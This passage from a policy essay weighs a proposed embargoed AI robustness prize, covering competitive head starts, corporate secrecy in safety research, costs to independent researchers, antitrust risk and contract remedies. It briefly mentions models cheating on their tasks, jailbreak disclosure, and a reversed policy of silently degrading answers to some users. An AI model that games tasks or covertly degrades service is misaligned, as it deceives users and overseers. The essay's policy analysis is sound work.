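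All of this depends on the funder being able to pay. Delaney advises setting up a prize through a funder that is very unlikely to go bankrupt. The FTX Future Fund, which suggested the robustness prize, shut down within a year of opening. A funder that pays in instalments should therefore place the whole $10 million with an independent trustee before accepting entries.

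## Effects on competition and on independent researchers

While the robustness method is secret, companies and researchers outside the recipient group have to work without it. Publication ends only part of the harm to them, because a recipient may keep the customers it won during the embargo, and an outsider can't get back months spent on a problem that was already solved.

### How a head start could last

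Suppose developer A is two months ahead of developer B and seven months ahead of developer C. The panel gives the method to A and B but not to C. Suppose also, to keep the arithmetic simple, that training with the method is worth two months of progress to any developer:

| Situation | A's lead over B | A's lead over C |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nobody has the method | 2 months | 7 months |
| A and B have trained with it during the embargo | 2 months | 9 months |
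| C has also trained with it after publication | 2 months | 7 months |
| A finds the method itself and keeps it secret | 4 months | 9 months |

The embargo widens the gap between A and C by two months, and publication eventually closes it. A and B gain a lasting advantage only if they use those two months to produce something C can't copy from a paper.

A short lead can win customers for years. A hospital group choosing an image-reading system in May will probably pick the one that is hardest to fool. If it signs a three-year contract, C can't win it over by catching up in the autumn. Income from such contracts also pays for chips. The data saving could also have a lasting effect if A uses its better model to speed up its own research, because A would keep the results after C learned the method.

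Regulation could add to A's advantage. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks to evaluate and reduce those risks. During the embargo, A could meet a robustness standard with a method that also saves it money, while C would have to use something slower or less effective. A regulator impressed by A's results might raise the standard to a level C can't reach without the method. The panel could make this less likely by telling regulators the publication date in confidence.

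If the panel publishes its decision on each applicant, the companies it approves will probably advertise their approval as evidence of good security. C would be in a worse position than the smaller cloud companies that learned about Spectre from the news, because its customers would know that the panel had turned it down.

### What developers already keep private

The last row of the table is the best argument for early access. If A found the method itself, or hired the university team before it could enter the contest, B would fall two months further behind and C might never see a paper. Delivering the method to A and B on the same day prevents this. (If B found the method and kept it secret, B would catch up with A, so company secrecy doesn't always favour the leader.) For C, an embargo is worse than publication but better than company secrecy, and the comparison depends on how often developers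 keep safety work secret.

*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 forum post, lists reasons why AI companies might keep safety research private. A company that can make its models safer than anyone else's has an advantage with business customers, and stricter laws would increase that advantage. Some safety methods also make a product more useful, for example by stopping a model from cheating on its tasks. A company may hide a method it considers too expensive, because publishing it would lead people to ask why the company wasn't using it. It may also avoid describing a danger it can't yet fix.

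A commenter doubted part of this, arguing that business customers care about ordinary failures but hardly at all about whether a supplier slightly raises the risk of human extinction, since everyone shares that harm. On this view, a company gains little by hoarding a method that prevents only catastrophes. The robustness method is different because customers would pay for a model that is harder to fool.

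The post also gives legitimate reasons for withholding research:

- The work may speed up AI progress as well as improve safety.
- It may describe a jailbreak that still works on a released model.
- Early findings may cause a false alarm.
- Future models may train on papers about AI misbehaviour and learn to behave that way, although the researcher who named this effect doubts that self-censorship would make much difference.

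Only the first applies to the robustness method. The author also thinks most unpublished safety work probably stays unpublished for duller reasons. Writing a good paper takes time, and many engineering improvements don't seem important enough for one.

The evidence about what companies publish is anecdotal. A former OpenAI employee wrote in July 2025 that the company doesn't publish most of its safety work. Leo Gao, who worked there, said that it publishes most of its research on existential risk, but added that he might be better than most at ignoring pressure. Steven Adler, who had left, said he had met resistance to publishing such work. Two people at Anthropic described a fairly permissive policy in which teams weigh the value of a paper against the effort of writing it. None of these people identified a safety method that a company held back to protect its lead. The author is confident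 that developers keep some safety research private, but is much less sure why, and suggests comparing publication rates for safety papers and other papers over time.

#### Google DeepMind's six-month embargo

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers also often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), could not imagine the company now releasing its papers on the transformer, the design behind most large language models.

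Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that the company said it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to research. Google DeepMind also said it still publishes hundreds of papers, according to ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*. But insiders said that papers on generative AI had become almost impossible to publish. The company reportedly held back one paper that found Gemini weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on security weaknesses in an OpenAI product because it might look like retaliation. Google DeepMind said it publishes security papers after giving the affected company a chance to act.

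Google DeepMind embargoes papers so that competitors can't benefit from them, whereas the prize panel would give the method to several competitors at once. The insiders' complaint is still relevant, because a paper that needs several people's approval as well as a six-month delay might not be published even after the embargo ends. Recipients should therefore have no say in whether the prize-winning paper is published.

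Secrecy may also drive researchers away. In spring 2023, Google DeepMind was hiring about 12 people in research and advanced engineering for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it was hiring only about two. The data company behind these figures thinks the publication rules may have contributed. Staff who spoke to Nolan also blamed low morale, rivals' cash offers and the chance to own shares in companies about to go public, so the effect of the rules is unclear.

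Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, acknowledged in a January 2026 interview that commercial pressure had made research less open. He called this a shame but understandable. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* (Albergotti, 2026), which reports the interview, lists the retreat from openness among the things slowing AI down, and Hassabis said that slower progress might be good. That is a point in favour of secrecy, provided secrecy doesn't slow safety research just as much.

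#### Crash data from self-driving cars

Makers of self-driving cars also treat safety knowledge as a commercial asset. For *My Precious Crash Data*, Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues (2025) interviewed twelve people who work with records of crashes and near-crashes at such companies. These records could help every company make its cars safer, but companies rarely share more than the law requires. The interviewees regarded their safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and one, quoted in "On closed-door AI safety research", called the data "the new gold". They also worried that the way a company selects and labels its data would reveal how it builds its models.

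A method from a university team contains no information about the companies that receive it, which removes one of the main barriers to sharing. That barrier returns when the panel asks recipients to report how the method performed in their own models. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest separating knowledge that is essential to safety, which companies should share, from design details they can keep private. The panel could similarly ask for error rates and examples of failures but not for a description of the model.

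Twelve interviews can't show how common this attitude is, and the two industries have different incentives. Regulators generally expect a carmaker to demonstrate safety before it puts driverless cars on the road, but a company can release a language model with much less proof. Carmakers therefore probably gain more from keeping safety knowledge secret, at least until AI law becomes stricter.

### What independent researchers lose

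Suppose 40 independent researchers are working on robustness to altered images when the embargo begins. In six months they will put in 20 person-years of work, some of it rediscovering what the winners already know. A March notice that doesn't name the problem protects the secret from rival companies, but it also means that researchers who would otherwise have moved on to something else keep working on the problem.

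Duplicated work wouldn't all be wasted, because a second team with a different set-up might find a weakness that the winners missed. If that team published the same method, the embargo would end and everyone would benefit. But a doctoral student who spends six months on a method and then sees it win a prize has lost much of the credit.

Other researchers would be studying models that no longer resemble the ones in use. Someone might spend the spring developing an attack on open-weight models, then find in July that it fails on the recipients' new models and have no way of knowing why. Secrecy can also leave problems neglected, because outsiders assume that the companies are handling them.

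Independent researchers can't criticise a method they haven't read, and employees of the companies that receive it may not feel free to criticise it publicly. Google DeepMind employees told the Washington Post that a broad non-disparagement agreement discourages them from speaking publicly about the dangers of AI, according to the Bulgarian report *Google сплашва служителите си, за да не говорят за опасностите*. The employees weren't sure that Google would or could enforce the agreement, but one said its aim was to intimidate. A prize contract should therefore let a recipient's staff report faults in the method directly to the panel, regardless of any other agreement they have signed.

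An outsider who noticed something wrong with a recipient's model would also need a way to report it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies. Outsiders need access to the models too, but Konwinski writes in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that universities are essentially unable to work with state-of-the-art systems. He describes a 2026 Anthropic policy that could silently make answers worse for users who seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers complained, but Konwinski objects that a private company had assumed the decision was its to make.

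He takes the risks of advanced AI seriously but opposes restricting access for the sake of safety, because he thinks open criticism made fields such as medicine and aviation safer. He proposes instead a research commons with frontier-scale computing power, supported by public and philanthropic money. A prize funder with a billion dollars could help fund one, although training a single frontier model can cost more than the whole prize.

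A more pessimistic argument, made in 2023, is that private research by AI companies has already made most independent safety work ineffective, because outsiders don't know what the companies know. The suggested remedy is a private research space where one or more AI safety labs let outsiders read their unpublished work. The outsiders would accept confidentiality, limits on publication and a ban on working for competitors, but they would have no boss and no salary. Few capable people might join, because academics need to publish, and each new reader would add to the risk of a leak. A space shared by several labs would be more attractive because one agreement would give access to all their work.

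The claim that independent work is mostly ineffective seems too strong. Open-weight models have recently been only months behind the frontier, so outsiders have something realistic to study. A safety prize also makes sense only if people outside the leading companies can still find things those companies need. The private research space would be easier to run for a prize than for a company's whole research programme. Someone who signed in March would know they could publish in June or September, which is a tolerable wait even for a doctoral student.

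### Rivals and competition law

Sending valuable information to several rivals at once raises a question under competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the legal scholar Felstead (2026) expects that most safety collaborations would survive a challenge, but he worries that companies will avoid them because they can't be sure of that.

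Delivering the method is probably the safest part of the plan. The US National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research projects. If the parties notify the government, the act can also limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. Felstead's longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the act's definition of a joint venture is broad enough to cover many kinds of safety research, including exchanges of research information.

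The conditions attached to the method are riskier. If recipients learned one another's release dates, they could compete less hard without agreeing to, so the safety institute that holds their training plans should keep each company's plans from the others. The riskiest condition is the promise not to use the data saving to train a larger model, because a court could treat it as an agreement to limit output. The joint-research act doesn't protect agreements about how the parties supply their products, whether the terms require something or restrict it, so even a duty to use the method in the next released model might be unprotected. That wouldn't automatically make the duty illegal, but the recipients would be less sure of their legal position.

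A separate contract between the funder and each recipient may not solve this. Felstead considers a similar scheme in which each developer signs with the same auditor and promises to pause if any developer's model fails a safety test. He thinks a court could still see this as a coordinated limit on output, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers' case. In a later Lawfare article, he describes a coordinated pause as the kind of collaboration most likely to raise competition concerns. A prize organiser who limits capability research would reduce the racing problem much more by binding every recipient, but doing so is also most likely to look like a cartel.

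If a law or regulation imposed the limit, the companies would be free to comply. Otherwise the organiser could ask the US Department of Justice for a business review, in which officials give guidance on a specific proposal. It should do this before the contest opens, because a review could take up much of a short embargo. Felstead also wants the government to replace the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that it withdrew in December 2024, and to include explicit protection for safety research. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much here, because their general protection applied to groups with no more than 20% of a market, and five frontier developers would probably have far more.

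Official approval wouldn't stop C from suing, since private companies can bring their own cases. C's best argument might be that its rivals had conspired to keep it out, which is a good reason to give recipients no vote on who else gets the method. An organiser with recipients in Europe would also need advice on European law.

### Which remedies would work

Several contract terms could reduce these harms, but some are much easier to enforce than others:

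| Remedy | Harm it targets | Enforceability |
|---|---|---|
| Equal delivery times | One recipient gains on another | Easy, because the panel sends the files |
| Duty to apply the method | Recipients leave the safety benefit unused | Fairly good, if assessors can inspect the training |
| Bar on capability use | Recipients pull further ahead | Poor, and legally risky |
| Reciprocal sharing | Recipients hide faults and improvements | Good for test results, poor for ideas |
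| Places for independent researchers | Nobody independent can criticise the method | Easy, because the panel chooses them |
| Guaranteed publication date | Everyone else has to work without the method | Easy, if recipients can't block it |

Developers that receive the research at the same time may not benefit equally. If developer A starts a large training run in April and developer B starts one in August, A gets a model trained with the method four months earlier. The panel could forbid everyone from releasing such a model before a common date, but that would delay the safety benefit and look like another limit on output. It would do better to choose a delivery date that suits as many planned runs as possible and accept some unfairness.

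A duty to apply the method stops a recipient from shelving it because it is expensive or inconvenient. The duty doesn't help C and may make its position worse, since the recipients' products improve faster when all of them have to use the method. The duty is worth having for safety, but the organiser shouldn't present it as protecting competition.

The ban on using the research for capabilities work is the only term that directly addresses the data saving, but assessors would struggle to check compliance even with the deposited training plans. A shorter embargo is a more practical substitute because it reduces the time when only recipients can use the saving, and nobody has to monitor how they use it.

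Reciprocal sharing could be narrow or broad. Under a narrow rule, recipients would send the panel their test results, any faults they found and any changes that made the method safer. The panel would pass these to the other recipients and publish them when the embargo ended. Assessors could compare the reports with a company's internal records, but those records may not include every improvement its engineers thought of. A broad rule would require each applicant to contribute a safety result that it had kept private. This would directly address hoarding, but a company could contribute a trivial result or classify its best safety work as capability research. The broad rule might also discourage companies from doing safety research that they would have to share.

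Adding ten independent researchers to the 200 people who know about the method would increase the chance of a leak from about 18% to 19%, if each person has the 0.1% risk assumed earlier. That small increase is worth accepting to get criticism from people who don't work for a recipient. The ten researchers would need pay, computing power and a written right to publish their criticisms on the day the embargo ends. The panel should choose them, because recipients might pick friendly critics. They could look for faults on everyone's behalf, but other independent researchers would still duplicate work and study outdated models.

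The guaranteed date matters most to those researchers and to C. The funder could give the paper and code to an independent trustee before the panel sends anything to A and B. The trustee would be instructed to publish on 1 June unless the panel uses its single extension, and on 1 September at the latest. The winners would also have the right to publish on that date, so no recipient could keep the method secret by persuading the panel to wait. A court or government could still intervene. Even if the trustee publishes on 1 June, a developer that needs two months to test the method can't begin a large training run with it before August, and by then the hospital group may already have signed with A.
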